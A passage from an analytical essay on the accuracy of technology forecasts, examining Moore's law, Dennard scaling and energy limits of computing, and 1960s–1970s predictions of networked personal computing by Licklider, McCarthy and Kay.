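| 1985 | Intel 386 | 275,000 | 294,000 |
| 2000 | Intel Pentium 4 | 42 million | 53 million |
| 2010 | Intel and AMD processors | over 1 billion | 1.7 billion |
| 2015 | Nvidia graphics chip | over 9 billion | 9.6 billion |
| 2025 | Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 208 billion | 309 billion |

Over 54 years the average doubling time is just over two years. The last row slightly overstates the trend, because Nvidia reaches 208 billion transistors by joining two pieces of silicon in one package. The comparison also mixes general processors with graphics chips, which tend to hold more transistors. Neither problem matters much over 26 doublings, because an error of a factor of two is only one doubling, or about two years of growth.

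If the yearly doubling Moore forecast in 1965 had continued until 2025, a single chip would hold 2⁶⁶, or about 7 × 10¹⁹, components. That is some 350 million times as many as Nvidia's chip has, and about seventy times the number of transistors the whole industry was making each year in the mid-2000s, which Moore put at just over 10¹⁸. A chip of eight square centimetres, close to the largest that standard equipment can print in one piece, would have had one component for every atom on its surface by about 2011. Yearly doubling could not have lasted fifty years, but Moore had forecast it for only ten, and over that period the forecast was excellent.

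People who expected the trend to end soon were less accurate than those who extended the two-year rate. *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly on The Technium, reports that IBM scientists predicted in 1978 that Moore's law had ten years left, and in 1988 again gave it ten years. Moore was also cautious, saying in 1995 that he had never been able to see more than a couple of generations ahead in any detail and had no idea what would happen once the lines on chips were narrower than 0.18 microns. Manufacturers passed that point within a few years.

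### One law or several

A serious objection to this record is that Moore's law is a series of different laws, each replacing the last when the industry changed, and that the common name makes them look like one long success. The 1965 version was an economic argument about the cheapest chip, while the 1975 version concerned the most complex chip and rested on technical factors. By the 1990s journalists were writing that performance doubled every 18 months, which is a different quantity at a different rate. Moore insisted that he had never said 18 months, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. He also remarked in 1995 that the term had come to cover almost anything in the industry that makes a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

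Moore's choice of data also makes progress look more regular. His 1975 graph has no points between 1965 and 1968, and he explained in 1979 that few products from those years had been easy to find that came close to the limit of what was possible. He was plotting what manufacturers could achieve, so leaving out simpler chips made sense. But when Noyce reprinted the graph in 1977 for a wider audience, he did not say that it showed only selected chips, so readers could take it for an unbroken record of the industry.

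The 1975 revision also looks less prophetic given what happened to CCD memory. Moore predicted a gradual slowdown that would begin after several more generations of CCD memory, which then failed. People remembered the forecast for its new rate of growth, which turned out to be right.

This objection defeats the popular claim that Moore foresaw fifty years of progress from five data points, but it is much weaker against his 1975 forecast of the rate. He published that forecast before the slowdown, gave a reason others could check, and stated a number that transistor counts have stayed close to for five decades. Mack also thinks the law has changed its meaning repeatedly, but he accepts that the number of transistors in processors has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. It seems fairest to credit Moore with two successful forecasts, each made for about ten years, the second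 of which happened to hold for far longer.

### Did the industry make the forecast come true?

Moore's law may also have held for so long because chipmakers adopted it as a target and worked to meet it. If so, its accuracy would be due more to the industry's discipline than to foresight, and other industries might have matched that accuracy by setting equally bold targets.

Moore accepted much of this. In a 1996 passage quoted by Kelly, he called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because every company knew that it would fall behind its competitors if it didn't keep to the predicted pace. Van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes him as saying that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress". Craig Barrett, then Intel's chief executive, described it in 2002 as "a fundamental expectation that everybody at Intel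 buys into".

Ted Hoff, an Intel engineer, used the forecast to judge how complex a processor the company could make for a calculator from the Japanese firm Busicom. That project led to Intel's first microprocessor. Designing a complex chip might take a year, and its market might need another year to develop, so a company had to guess what it would be able to manufacture by then.

In the 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, turned the trend into a formal plan. Its technology roadmap set out how well equipment and materials would have to perform for each new generation of chips, and by what date. Such a plan is useful because a chipmaker can't print finer lines until many suppliers are ready, and no supplier wants to be years early. The historian David Brock, whom Kelly quotes, thinks the roadmap "transformed Moore’s law from a prediction to a self-fulfilling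 prophecy".

The best evidence that expectations had a real effect is that the trend towards smaller dimensions sped up because companies knew about it. By Moore's account, the industry had been introducing a new generation of manufacturing technology about every three years. Once companies recognized the pattern, they moved to every two years to get ahead of one another.

But belief alone can't explain the growth. Kelly points out that battery makers would also have profited from a prophecy of rapid doubling, yet the energy a battery can store has risen far more slowly. And the storage density of magnetic disks began growing exponentially in 1956, long before anyone called that trend a law. Kelly concludes that money and expectations can change the slope of such curves, but that the curves themselves depend on the materials.

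Wafers, the discs from which chips are cut, did not keep growing at their early rate. In 1975 Moore noted that they had been growing about as fast as chips and could be expected to go on growing. A colleague at Intel later told him that this implied a wafer 57 inches across by 2000, but manufacturers reached only 12 inches. They had the same engineers, investors and respect for Moore's predictions, but growing wafers at that rate was neither possible nor worth paying for.

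Competition would also have pushed companies along the curve even if Moore had made no forecast. Moore observed that finished silicon had cost roughly a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had been in the business. A company that fell a generation behind therefore paid as much for its silicon as its rivals did but got fewer transistors from it. When most American firms were late with the 64-kilobit memory around 1980, Japanese firms took much of the market.

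The dates also count against the strong version of the claim. Carver Mead, an electrical engineer at the California Institute of Technology, coined the name "Moore's law" some years after the 1965 article, so an industry-wide belief in a law can explain little of the growth up to 1975. The roadmap came more than fifteen years after Moore forecast the two-year rate. Shared targets probably helped keep the pace steady and at times raised it, but they worked because there was still room to make the lines finer, as Moore had argued in 1975.

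## Why smaller transistors were also faster and cheaper

Finer lines fitted more transistors on a chip, which alone would have made them worth pursuing. They also made each transistor faster and reduced the energy it used. Engineers usually have to trade such gains against one another. A faster car, for example, burns more fuel and costs more to build. A gain in performance or cost that comes from making a device's working parts smaller is a scale-down benefit, and shrinking transistors brought several of these benefits at once.

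### Early arguments for small electronics

In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, a talk given in December 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman (1960) argued that computers had to shrink to do much more. The machines of the day filled rooms and could not recognize a face. Feynman guessed that a computer that could, built from existing parts, would be the size of the Pentagon. The world might not have enough germanium for its transistors, and it would need the output of a major power system. It would also be slow, because no signal travels faster than light. Light takes about a microsecond to cross 300 metres, roughly the length of one side of the Pentagon, but only a tenth of a nanosecond to cross 3 centimetres.

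Feynman saw nothing in the laws of physics to prevent computer parts from being made enormously smaller. He suggested wires 10 to 100 atoms thick and circuits a few tenths of a micron across. He estimated that all the world's books held 10¹⁵ bits, which would fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide at about 100 atoms per bit.

Feynman was better at judging what was possible than when it would happen. He offered $1,000 for an electric motor one sixty-fourth of an inch on a side and another $1,000 for a page of text shrunk 25,000 times in each direction, and he expected people to claim both prizes soon. An engineer built the motor within a year, but nobody claimed the second prize until 1985. The talk does not seem to have guided the chip industry either. Eigler notes in *Feynman's Vision* that it became famous only in the 1990s.

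Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, studied the scaling of electronic components at the Stanford Research Institute. He had worked at an aeronautics laboratory where researchers tested models in wind tunnels, and his 1960 conference paper, *Microelectronics and the Art of Similitude*, applied the same kind of reasoning about how a device's behaviour changes with its size to circuits. According to The New York Times' *It's Moore's Law, but Another Had the Idea First* (2005), Moore heard Engelbart lecture on the subject, possibly in 1960. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Engelbart's Law* credits him with predicting ever smaller and cheaper digital technology, and says "he actually did the math". He anticipated the physical argument for shrinking components, but not Moore's forecast with specific dates.

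Thomas Stanley of the electronics company RCA pointed out in 1962 that the metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) transistor was especially suited to shrinking, according to the Computer History Museum's *1974*. The length that limits its speed runs along the surface of the chip, where finer printing can shorten it directly, whereas the critical dimension in the rival bipolar transistor runs down into the silicon.

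### Dennard's rules

In 1970 managers at IBM challenged a research department to build a chip memory that could replace certain magnetic disks. Dale Critchlow, who ran the department, recalls in *MOSFET Scaling* (1999) that the target was a thousandth of a cent per bit, about a thousandth of what main memory then cost. The plan required shrinking transistors from about 5 microns to 1. Critchlow and Robert Dennard decided to scale down a transistor they already understood instead of designing a new one. Dennard and Fritz Gaensslen worked out the scaling rules within days.

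In a MOS transistor, current flows through a channel in the silicon between two terminals, the source and the drain. A third terminal, the gate, sits above the channel, separated from it by a thin insulating layer. A voltage on the gate draws charge into the channel, which turns the transistor on.

Shrinking a transistor without lowering its voltage strengthens the electric field (voltage divided by distance), and a strong enough field damages the insulator. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, therefore divided every dimension and voltage by the same factor k and multiplied the doping, the concentration of added impurity atoms in the silicon, by k. The heavier doping shrinks the electrically depleted regions around the source and drain, which would otherwise spread into the channel and weaken the gate's control.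 Under these rules, known as Dennard scaling, the field stays the same and charges move at the same speed over a shorter distance.

The other effects follow from a few formulas:

- The gate and channel form a capacitor, a device that stores charge. Its capacitance is proportional to width × length / insulator thickness, so it changes by (1/k × 1/k) / (1/k) = 1/k.
- The current is proportional to (width / length) × voltage² / insulator thickness. The ratio of width to length is unchanged, voltage² falls by k², and the thinner insulator gives back one factor of k. Current therefore changes by 1/k.
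- The delay is the time the current needs to supply the gate's charge, or capacitance × voltage / current. It changes by (1/k × 1/k) / (1/k) = 1/k.
- The power is voltage × current, so it changes by 1/k². Each transistor's area changes by 1/k² too, which leaves the power per unit of area unchanged.

The last column of the table uses k = 1.4, which roughly halves the area of each transistor.

| Quantity | Change after a shrink by k | With k = 1.4 |
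|---|---|---|
| Length, width and insulator thickness | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Voltage | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Capacitance | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Current | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Delay | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 0.51 |
| Energy per switching event (power × delay) | 1/k³ | 0.36 |
| Transistors per unit of area | k² | 1.96 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a chip has a million transistors, runs at 100 megahertz (100 million cycles a second) on 3.5 volts, and uses 10 watts. Shrinking the transistors' dimensions by a factor of 1.4 lets a chip of the same area hold 1.96 million of them and run at 140 megahertz on 2.5 volts. It can perform 2.7 times as many switching operations per second, still on 10 watts. If the designer would rather save power, a million of the smaller transistors running at the original speed need half the area and 3.6 watts.

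Smaller transistors are cheaper because about twice as many fit on a wafer after the shrink. If the wafer costs the same to process and the same share of chips work, each transistor costs about half as much. Even if the new process makes the wafer 20 percent more expensive, the cost per transistor falls by about 40 percent.

Dennard and colleagues tested the rules by building one transistor with an insulator 100 nanometres thick and another with an insulator one fifth as thick. When they plotted the smaller device's voltages and currents on scales reduced by five, its curves nearly matched those of the larger one. They cautioned that the exact match in current was probably luck, since better measurements showed charges moving about 10 percent less freely in the more heavily doped silicon. Critchlow quotes Dennard's recollection that many in the audience laughed when he presented the idea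 of a 20-nanometre insulator in 1972, because they thought 100 nanometres was near the practical limit.

### Fifteen years at five volts

The 2026 Shape of Code blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* argues that the number of transistors per chip could not have kept growing for decades without these rules, because chips would have overheated. Overheating was a real danger, but the industry didn't follow the rules for much of that time. Critchlow reports that chipmakers kept their supply voltage at 5 volts from about the mid-1970s to the late 1980s while repeatedly shrinking their transistors. Customers had built their systems around 5-volt parts and did not want to change.

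If the voltage stays fixed, shrinking a transistor's dimensions by a factor of k raises the current by a factor of k and, ideally, cuts the delay by a factor of k². But each transistor uses k times as much power in 1/k² of the area, so power per unit of area rises by a factor of k³. That is 2.7 times per generation for k = 1.4, and 125 times for a fivefold shrink. Power per unit of area rose less in actual chips, partly because charges stop speeding up in strong fields, which limits both the current and the gain in speed.

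Chipmakers could delay lowering voltages because many transistors of the late 1970s could have withstood more than 5 volts, and better insulators and transistor designs later allowed stronger electric fields. They also adopted complementary MOS (CMOS), which pairs two kinds of transistor so that almost no current flows except during switching. By about 1990, heat and reliability problems were serious enough to force chipmakers to lower voltages, first to 3.3 volts and then to 2.5 and 1.8.

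Dennard scaling does not seem to have been necessary throughout. Under its rules, a large shrink could bring more speed without more heat, and they described industry practice fairly well from about 1990 until the mid-2000s. Before about 1990, engineers had other ways to keep chips cool.

### How much room was left

How long such gains can continue depends partly on physical headroom, the distance between a technology's present performance and the limit set by physical law. The best-known limit on the energy of computing dates from 1961, when the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer calculated the least energy needed to erase one bit. Before erasure the bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it has one known value. Reducing two possible states to one lowers the memory's entropy, so the surroundings must absorb at least

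E = k_B × T × ln 2

as heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant (unrelated to the shrink factor k) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The table roughly compares transistors by the energy stored in a charged gate, which is half the capacitance times the voltage squared. Critchlow gives dimensions and voltages for the transistor that IBM shrank and for the most advanced chips of the late 1990s. The calculations for the first two rows assume square gates. Modern gates wrap around the channel, so the last row uses a typical capacitance of about 0.1 femtofarads (10⁻¹⁶ farads).

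| Transistor | Voltage | Energy to charge the gate | Multiple of Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1960s, 5-micron channel | 20 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹² joules | 600 million |
| About 2000, 0.15-micron channel | 1.8 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules | 110,000 |
| Mid-2020s | 0.7 | about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules | about 9,000 |

These figures cover the gate alone. A working circuit also has to charge wires and other gates, which can easily multiply the energy by ten or more.

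A practical switch cannot operate at Landauer's limit, because random thermal motion would keep flipping it. In a simple model, a switching event with energy E has an error probability of e^(−E/(k_B × T)). A chip with a billion transistors, each switching a billion times a second, has about 3 × 10²⁵ events a year. To expect only one error a year, each event needs about 59 × k_B × T, or about 85 times Landauer's limit. (Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle use less.) Transistors of the late 1960s used about 7 million times more energy than the 59 × k_B × T needed for this reliability. By comparison, a power station that turned 40 percent of its heat into electricity could have improved by at most a factor of 2.5.

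For whole computers, progress is easier to measure as computations per unit of electricity. In 2011 the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and three colleagues found that this number had doubled about every 1.6 years from 1946 to 2009, a trend now called Koomey's law. Over 63 years, that is about 40 doublings, or a trillionfold improvement. Dennard's rules would produce the same rate if engineers shrank transistors by a factor of 1.4 every 2.3 years, since each shrink cuts the energy per switching event to 36% of its former value. But the trend began with vacuum tubes, so these rules can explain only part of it. Koomey and Samuel Naffziger later found that the doubling time since 2000 had been more than two and a half years, as Dennard scaling broke down.

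An observer in the 1960s could have calculated the headroom, but a large gap to a physical limit does not by itself predict rapid progress. The Boeing 707 flew at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so air travel also had plenty of headroom. The difference is that shrinking a transistor reduces the energy it needs, while doubling a passenger's speed requires four times the kinetic energy, even without air resistance.

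### Why information could shrink and passengers could not

Moore liked to imagine cars that had improved as quickly as chips. In a recording held by the Science History Institute, he describes one that travels at several million miles an hour, gets a million miles to the gallon, and costs less than an evening's parking, and a member of an audience pointed out that it would also be tiny.

A computer's product is information, and a bit means the same thing whether it is a hole in a card or a small packet of electrons. A bit needs enough energy and material for a machine to read it reliably, but has no other minimum useful size. By contrast, a passenger weighs perhaps 80 kilograms and needs a seat, and someone who needs a kilowatt-hour to heat a room cannot use less. Feynman made much the same point when he wrote that a miniature car "would only be useful for the mites to drive around in".

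The Los Angeles Times' *A Law of Continuing Returns* calculated in 2005 that if air travel had followed Moore's law, a flight from New York to Paris that took seven hours and cost $900 in 1978 would take less than a second and cost about a penny. A plane covering that distance in one second would travel at about 5,800 kilometres a second. At that speed, one 80-kilogram passenger alone would have as much kinetic energy as the explosion of about 330,000 tons of TNT releases.

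Some parts of information technology cannot shrink indefinitely. People need screens they can read and keys they can press, and a radio signal must carry enough power to reach its receiver. But designers could keep those parts at a usable size while shrinking the rest.

In his 2013 book *Technology Change and the Rise of New Industries*, Jeffrey Funk, a scholar of technology management, distinguished technologies that benefit from smaller working parts, such as integrated circuits and magnetic disks, from those that benefit from larger equipment, such as ships, engines and chemical plants.

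Larger equipment gains from its size because volume grows faster than surface area. If a manufacturer doubles every side of a cubic tank, the tank holds eight times as much but needs only four times as much wall, so each litre needs half as much wall. Large engines also lose a smaller share of their heat through their surfaces. Feynman noted that a tiny petrol engine would not work because the heat would escape too quickly for the fuel to explode. Reactors and airliners also gained from size.

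Tanks can get cheaper per litre by growing and transistors can get cheaper by shrinking, but growth reaches practical limits much sooner. If a tank's cost is proportional to its wall area, halving its cost per litre ten times means making it 1,024 times as long on each side. A one-metre tank would become about a kilometre wide and hold about a billion times as much. Halving a transistor's area ten times only requires shrinking its length by a factor of 32, from 5 microns to 0.16, which is almost exactly what chipmakers did between 1970 and 2000.

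Chipmakers also gained from larger wafers and factories, so Funk's distinction doesn't divide industries cleanly. But engineers in the 1960s could have worked out the difference from geometry, without knowing which technologies would succeed.

### What the physics left to engineers

Shrinking explains only part of the progress in chips. Moore had already shown this for the number of components when he broke down the growth up to 1975, and it was also true of speed. Critchlow estimates that transistors became about 100 times faster between 1975 and 2000, while the clock frequency of leading processors rose about 3,000-fold over two and a half decades. He attributes the remaining factor of 30 to better circuits, CMOS, placing more functions on each chip, and improved processor designs. Faster transistors account for a little over half of the doublings in clock frequency.

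Some properties also did not scale. A transistor that is off still leaks a little current. The rate at which this leakage falls as the gate voltage drops depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size, so lowering the voltage at which transistors turn on makes them leak more. Dennard and colleagues recognized this in 1974 and warned that it would particularly affect memory chips, which need low leakage to hold their charge.

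Wires caused another problem. When a wire shrinks by k in every direction, its resistance rises by k and its capacitance falls by k. The time a signal takes to charge it stays about the same while the transistors get faster, so wire delays increasingly limit the chip's speed. Feynman had already called resistance a serious problem for small circuits. Engineers responded with thicker wires, more wiring layers and, in the late 1990s, copper in place of aluminium.

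The scaling rules also didn't cover how to manufacture the smaller parts. When Dennard's colleagues shrank an 8-kilobit memory from 3.75 microns to 1.25, existing etching methods worked for single transistors but not for densely packed ones. Hwa Yu, who co-wrote the 1974 paper, had to develop a dry etching process that cut downwards without spreading sideways.

Such work became increasingly expensive. The Chip History Center's *When the death of Moore's Law* puts the cost of two Intel factories from the 1990s at $1.1 billion and $1.3 billion. By the early 2020s a leading factory could cost as much as $20 billion, according to *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, and the price rose with each new generation. To cover these costs and still sell cheaper transistors, chipmakers had to produce and sell vastly more of them.

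## Networked personal computing as foreseen in the 1960s and 1970s

Chipmakers could sell vastly more transistors only if people found many more uses for computers. In 1960 most users handed their programs to an operator, who ran them in batches and returned printouts hours or days later. Over the next dozen years a few researchers, most of them American, predicted that people would work at screens, exchange messages and look up almost anything from home. They were mostly right about what people would do, but much less reliable about what kind of machine people would use and when ordinary households would have it.

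### What people would do with computers

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider argued that computers should search, calculate and plot while people set the goals and judged the results. For this to work, the computer had to respond at once. He based his argument partly on a record he kept of his own working hours in 1957, which showed that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think. When he compared six measurements of how well people understand speech through noise, for example, he spent several hours converting them to a common form and then saw the answer in a few seconds. Licklider admitted that one person's record is thin evidence, but office workers now use spreadsheets and search engines for much the same chores.

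By 1968 Douglas Engelbart had part of such a system working. *The Computer as a Communication Device* (Licklider and Taylor, 1968) describes a project meeting he held around six television monitors. Each speaker's outline appeared on the screens, and anyone at the table could move a shared pointer with a mouse. Licklider and Taylor thought the group did a week's work in two days. That December Engelbart demonstrated his system at a conference in San Francisco. *The Click Heard Round The World* (Jordan, 2004) lists videoconferencing, hyperlinks, text editing and the mouse among what he showed in 90 minutes. The demonstration proved that one well-funded laboratory could do all this, but Engelbart didn't tell the audience when everyone else would be able to, or at what price.

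Licklider and Robert Taylor, who directed computing research at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), extrapolated from that meeting to predict "on-line communities" of people who shared interests but lived far apart. Members would seldom telephone or travel purely for business, and each would have an OLIVER, a program that kept track of its owner's friends and priorities and handled minor matters.

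The computer scientist John McCarthy gave the most detailed account of home use in a paper for a 1970 conference (McCarthy, 1972). He described a keyboard and screen on which people would read any book or newspaper, reserve flights, compare prices and check whether other customers thought a baldness cure had worked. He predicted that publishing would become so cheap that a high school student who wrote well could compete with the New Yorker. In footnotes added in 2000, he noted that reading recommendations, travel bookings and product reviews had arrived, but clothes, furniture and cars made to each customer's design had not.

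An early forecast about payments also came true. In *The Computers of Tomorrow*, Greenberger (1964) expected shops to check a customer's balance through a terminal and charge the purchase to a card. He thought this could nearly eliminate cash and cheques. He also saw that the company running the system could earn money both by handling the sale and by selling data about it.

These forecasts all describe applications, but they are more specific than most of Kahn and Wiener's. For example, a reader can check whether people book hotels through a screen.

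### Why they expected shared computers

Almost all of these writers assumed that users would share large computers, because a machine that cost millions of dollars was too expensive to leave idle while one person thought. Under time-sharing, the computer switches between many users so quickly that each seems to have it to themselves. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) first demonstrated this in 1961. Licklider had already imagined "thinking centers" joined by fast communication lines, and Engelbart was also working with time-shared machines.

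Greenberger compared the future industry with electricity supply and thought it would probably contain one or two giant firms, or perhaps a regulated monopoly. Douglas Parkhill, a Canadian technologist, developed the comparison in his 1966 book, *The Challenge of the Computer Utility*. According to History of Information's *Douglas Parkhill Issues a Predictive Discussion of the Features of Cloud Computing*, he described an online service that would expand with demand and seem unlimited to its customers. This sounds like cloud computing, in which companies rent processing and storage in large data centres, but the summary includes only the features that match.

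In 1966 Manley Irwin of the Federal Communications Commission wrote that data centres should be selling computing to the public, much like electricity, within a decade, as quoted in History of Computer Communications' *Timesharing*. General Electric's managers assumed that within a couple of decades a company with its own computer would be as rare as one with its own power plant. Instead, by about 1990 companies had put computers on millions of desks. Amazon began renting out processing by the hour in 2006, forty years after Irwin's forecast. *At the Electronic Crossroads Once Again* compares the two periods and questions whether a true computer utility has ever existed.

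Licklider and Taylor's figures suggest why shared computers lost out to personal ones. They estimated what an hour of computer-aided communication would cost each user, and noted that processing and storage costs had been halving at least every two years for two decades. The last column applies three such halvings to those costs and leaves the others unchanged.

| Cost per user per hour | 1968 estimate | Six years later |
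|---|---|---|
| Console (screen and keyboard) | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Processing | $5.00 | $0.63 |
| Storage | $0.70 | $0.09 |
| Transmission | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Software | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Total | $10.70 | $5.72 |

Transmission rises from 28 percent of the total cost to 52 percent. After another six years, an hour's processing would cost about 8 cents, and few people would want to pay $3 for a telephone line to reach it. Licklider and Taylor clearly saw the problem of line costs, which they called the strongest damper on their hopes. They proposed a network in which small computers would combine many users' messages on the same lines. They did not consider that processing might become cheap enough to give everyone a computer.

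The history of time-sharing companies supports this explanation. History of Computer Communications reports that line charges made the service unprofitable for terminals more than about a hundred miles from the computer. In 1970, McCarthy thought lines were already cheap enough for time-sharing firms to compete across the United States, at least for customers using slow teleprinters.

Seventeen years later, McCarthy (1987) offered a different explanation in *Home Terminals Revisited*. His biggest error, he wrote, was expecting people to subscribe to services through terminals, when they bought home computers instead. But he denied that the home computer had won on cost. A terminal needed no disk drive or backups, and he was sure that his own, connected to a Stanford computer, was cheaper than an equivalent microcomputer. He thought products were easier to sell than services. The buyer of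 a computer takes the risk that it will go unused and, having paid for it, has a reason to learn how to use it. Many buyers also enjoy owning equipment, as with cameras and boats.

McCarthy was probably right that selling products had commercial advantages, but his household was a poor test of cost because he used a computer that his university already ran. A family far from the nearest time-sharing centre would have paid a very different amount.

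Graphics were another reason to keep the computer close to its user. McCarthy's paper says an ordinary telephone line carried 1,200 bits a second and needed 20 seconds to send a typed page. An uncompressed black-and-white picture of 512 by 512 dots has 262,144 bits and would have taken more than three and a half minutes to send, but a game or a moving drawing needs many pictures a second.

### The Dynabook and the Alto

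Alan Kay's *A Personal Computer for Children of All Ages* (1972) was the clearest exception to the consensus. Kay, a computer scientist at Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto, thought shared computers were useful, as libraries are, but that nobody wanted to depend on a library's opening hours all the time. He proposed the Dynabook, a notebook-sized computer that would weigh less than four pounds and cost no more than a television. In his opening story, two nine-year-olds link their Dynabooks to play a space game in a park, then rewrite the program to add the sun's gravity. One child's father reads business files on a plane. The machine would also copy books from a distant library, and Kay suggested that a touch-sensitive screen might replace its keyboard.

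Kay argued that a price of $500 was "not totally outrageous" by counting the chips. He needed one processor, sixteen memory chips and four controllers, and expected each to cost about $14 eventually, or $294 in all. Each memory chip had to hold 8,192 bits, but manufacturers were selling chips of 1,024 bits and had just announced one of 4,096, so Kay was relying on a further doubling. He acknowledged three "handwaves": the flat low-power screen, which nobody had built, the guess that so little memory would be enough, and the price.

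Alan Kay's laboratory at Xerox could not buy a Dynabook, but it could build a large, expensive machine that did some of the same things. When costs halve every two years, a $12,000 machine will cost $500 after about nine years. A laboratory that pays the higher price can spend those years writing software and learning what people do with the machine. Xerox's researchers planned this way, taking the falling cost of hardware as given.

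The result was the Alto, which first ran in 1973. It had a screen the shape of a sheet of paper, a mouse and a removable disk. A local network, Ethernet, connected it to other Altos and to printers. Xerox spent roughly $12,000 to build each one, and the price usually given for 1979 is about $32,000. Its basic memory of 128 kilobytes would have cost about $10,500 at Kay's 1972 price of one cent per bit, and about $3,700 at the price he gave for the newly announced chips. By the end of the decade Xerox had built well over a thousand Altos, mostly for its own staff and for universities.

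Apple's first Macintosh, which went on sale in 1984 for $2,495, had the same amount of memory, a mouse and a smaller screen of the same general kind. The laboratory had correctly predicted what such a computer would be like, but halving every two years was too optimistic for its price. Eleven years at that rate would have reduced $12,000 to about $270. The Macintosh cost nine times as much, partly because general prices had more than doubled and partly because screens, cases and retailing did not get cheaper as fast as chips did. Its retail price also included a profit, which the $12,000 did not.

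Xerox foresaw how people would use the technology but was not good at selling it. The Star, its office computer based on this research, appeared in 1981 at more than $16,000 per workstation and sold poorly.

### The dates

Licklider and Taylor's trend held up well. Licklider wrote in 1960 that storing a substantial part of the technical literature would take billions of bits and, unless things changed markedly, billions of dollars, or about a dollar per bit. Kay's price twelve years later was one cent per bit, which implies a halving every 1.8 years. Licklider based his storage forecast on 1960 prices, so he concluded that computers would hold references and figures but not whole papers or books. This was one of his few forecasts that were far too cautious. By 2000, McCarthy could point out that it cost less to keep a book on a disk than on a shelf.

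The forecasts of when people would use these systems are harder to score, because the answer depends on which people.

| Forecast | Date given | First users | Wider use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licklider: networked centres for research and thinking | 1970–1975 | Researchers, from 1969 | 1990s |
| Licklider and Taylor: large on-line communities | 1974 at the earliest | Researchers, early 1970s | 1990s |
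| McCarthy: a good display terminal for $500 to $1,000 | 1975 | Home computers, from 1977 | 1990s |
| Alan Kay: a notebook-size computer | "Near future" | Business users, 1980s | 2000s |

The researchers themselves got access roughly on time. ARPA's network, the ARPANET, connected its first computers in 1969 and later grew into the internet. The public waited about twenty years longer. Compute! (1985), a magazine for home users, reported computers in five million American homes, but daily use in only a minority of them. *Home Computers Bring Services to Users* (Garfinkel, 1990) described people who shopped, banked and read the news through home computers, which was still unusual enough to merit an article.

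McCarthy correctly predicted that terminals would get cheaper, but he expected the price to fall too quickly. A suitable terminal cost about $10,000 in 1970, so reaching his forecast of $500 to $1,000 in five years required the price to halve every 14 to 18 months. In 2000, he attributed the delay to the terminals being too elaborate. His longer-term forecast in *Home Computer Terminals* (1976) was more accurate. He wrote that terminals would begin to change how people conducted their personal business within five years and would transform it within twenty. Twenty years later, the change was well under way, though fewer than one in five American households had internet access.

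Kay gave a clearer date in his 1977 article *Microelectronics and the Personal Computer*, where he expected that in about a decade many people would own a notebook-size computer as powerful as a large machine of the time. Portable computers of roughly that size and power came around 1990, but were too expensive for most families. In 2010 Apple's iPad met Kay's limits on size and weight. It cost $499, which after inflation was only about a fifth of the $500 he had proposed. The iPad fulfilled less of Kay's idea of how children would learn, since he had wanted them to write and change their own programs. McCarthy likewise complained that pointing and clicking had left users with less control than he had expected.

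### Social effects and thinking machines

The forecasters were less accurate about how networks would affect society. Greenberger thought that detailed records of credit and markets could bring the United States within reach of a stable economy. Licklider and Taylor promised that life on line would be happier because people would choose their companions by common interests rather than proximity. People did gain that choice, but that doesn't mean they are happier. In *The Computer in Your Future*, a RAND Corporation paper, Ware (1967) expected constant retraining for everyone who did not retire before 1972.

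Licklider and Taylor also wrote, seemingly at least half in jest, that unemployment would disappear forever because the whole world would be needed to debug the network's software. They were more serious, and more accurate, when they asked whether being on line would be "a privilege or a right" and warned that a network open only to some people could widen the gap in intellectual opportunity.

Both McCarthy and Kay thought software would let readers escape advertising. People can install such filters, but McCarthy conceded in 2000 that intrusive advertising had not really disappeared. He had assumed that readers would pay a small price for each item, so publishers would not need to force advertisements on them. Many later services charged readers nothing and made money from advertising instead. McCarthy had also hoped that authors' revisions and easily found replies would bring opponents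 closer together, but he noted that this had not happened either. This fits Wise's finding that forecasts of a technology's effects were less accurate than forecasts of the technology itself.

Licklider was more cautious about artificial intelligence than the specialists he relied on. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left five years to develop the partnership between people and computers and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500", a range too wide to be much of a forecast. In 1980, machines were still nowhere near that kind of independent thought.

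Licklider was more definite about speech recognition. He reported that several organizations would gladly undertake to build, within five years, a machine that recognized 2,000 clearly spoken words. Two or three years earlier, the estimate had been ten or fifteen years. It had shrunk because researchers hoped that computers would speed up the study of speech, and even that clever programs could work without much knowledge of it. In Kay's 1972 story, a businessman still wishes his Dynabook had the "long-promised" speech recognition. In 1976, sixteen years after Licklider's paper, a leading ARPA-funded system recognized about 1,000 words.

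Cheaper circuits helped with both problems, but nobody had a curve showing how much computing either would take. By contrast, an engineer could estimate the cost of storing and displaying text by counting the bits.

### Forecasts or plans

These people were unusually well placed to make their predictions come true. In October 1962 Licklider became the first director of ARPA's computing office. History of Computer Communications reports that he favoured time-sharing projects and started new ones where none existed, including one at MIT that received $3 million a year. By 1967 the office was spending an estimated $12 million or more on time-sharing. The 1968 article mentions a planned network of 14 computers, funded by Taylor's office. Taylor then moved to Xerox, where he managed many of the researchers who built the Alto.

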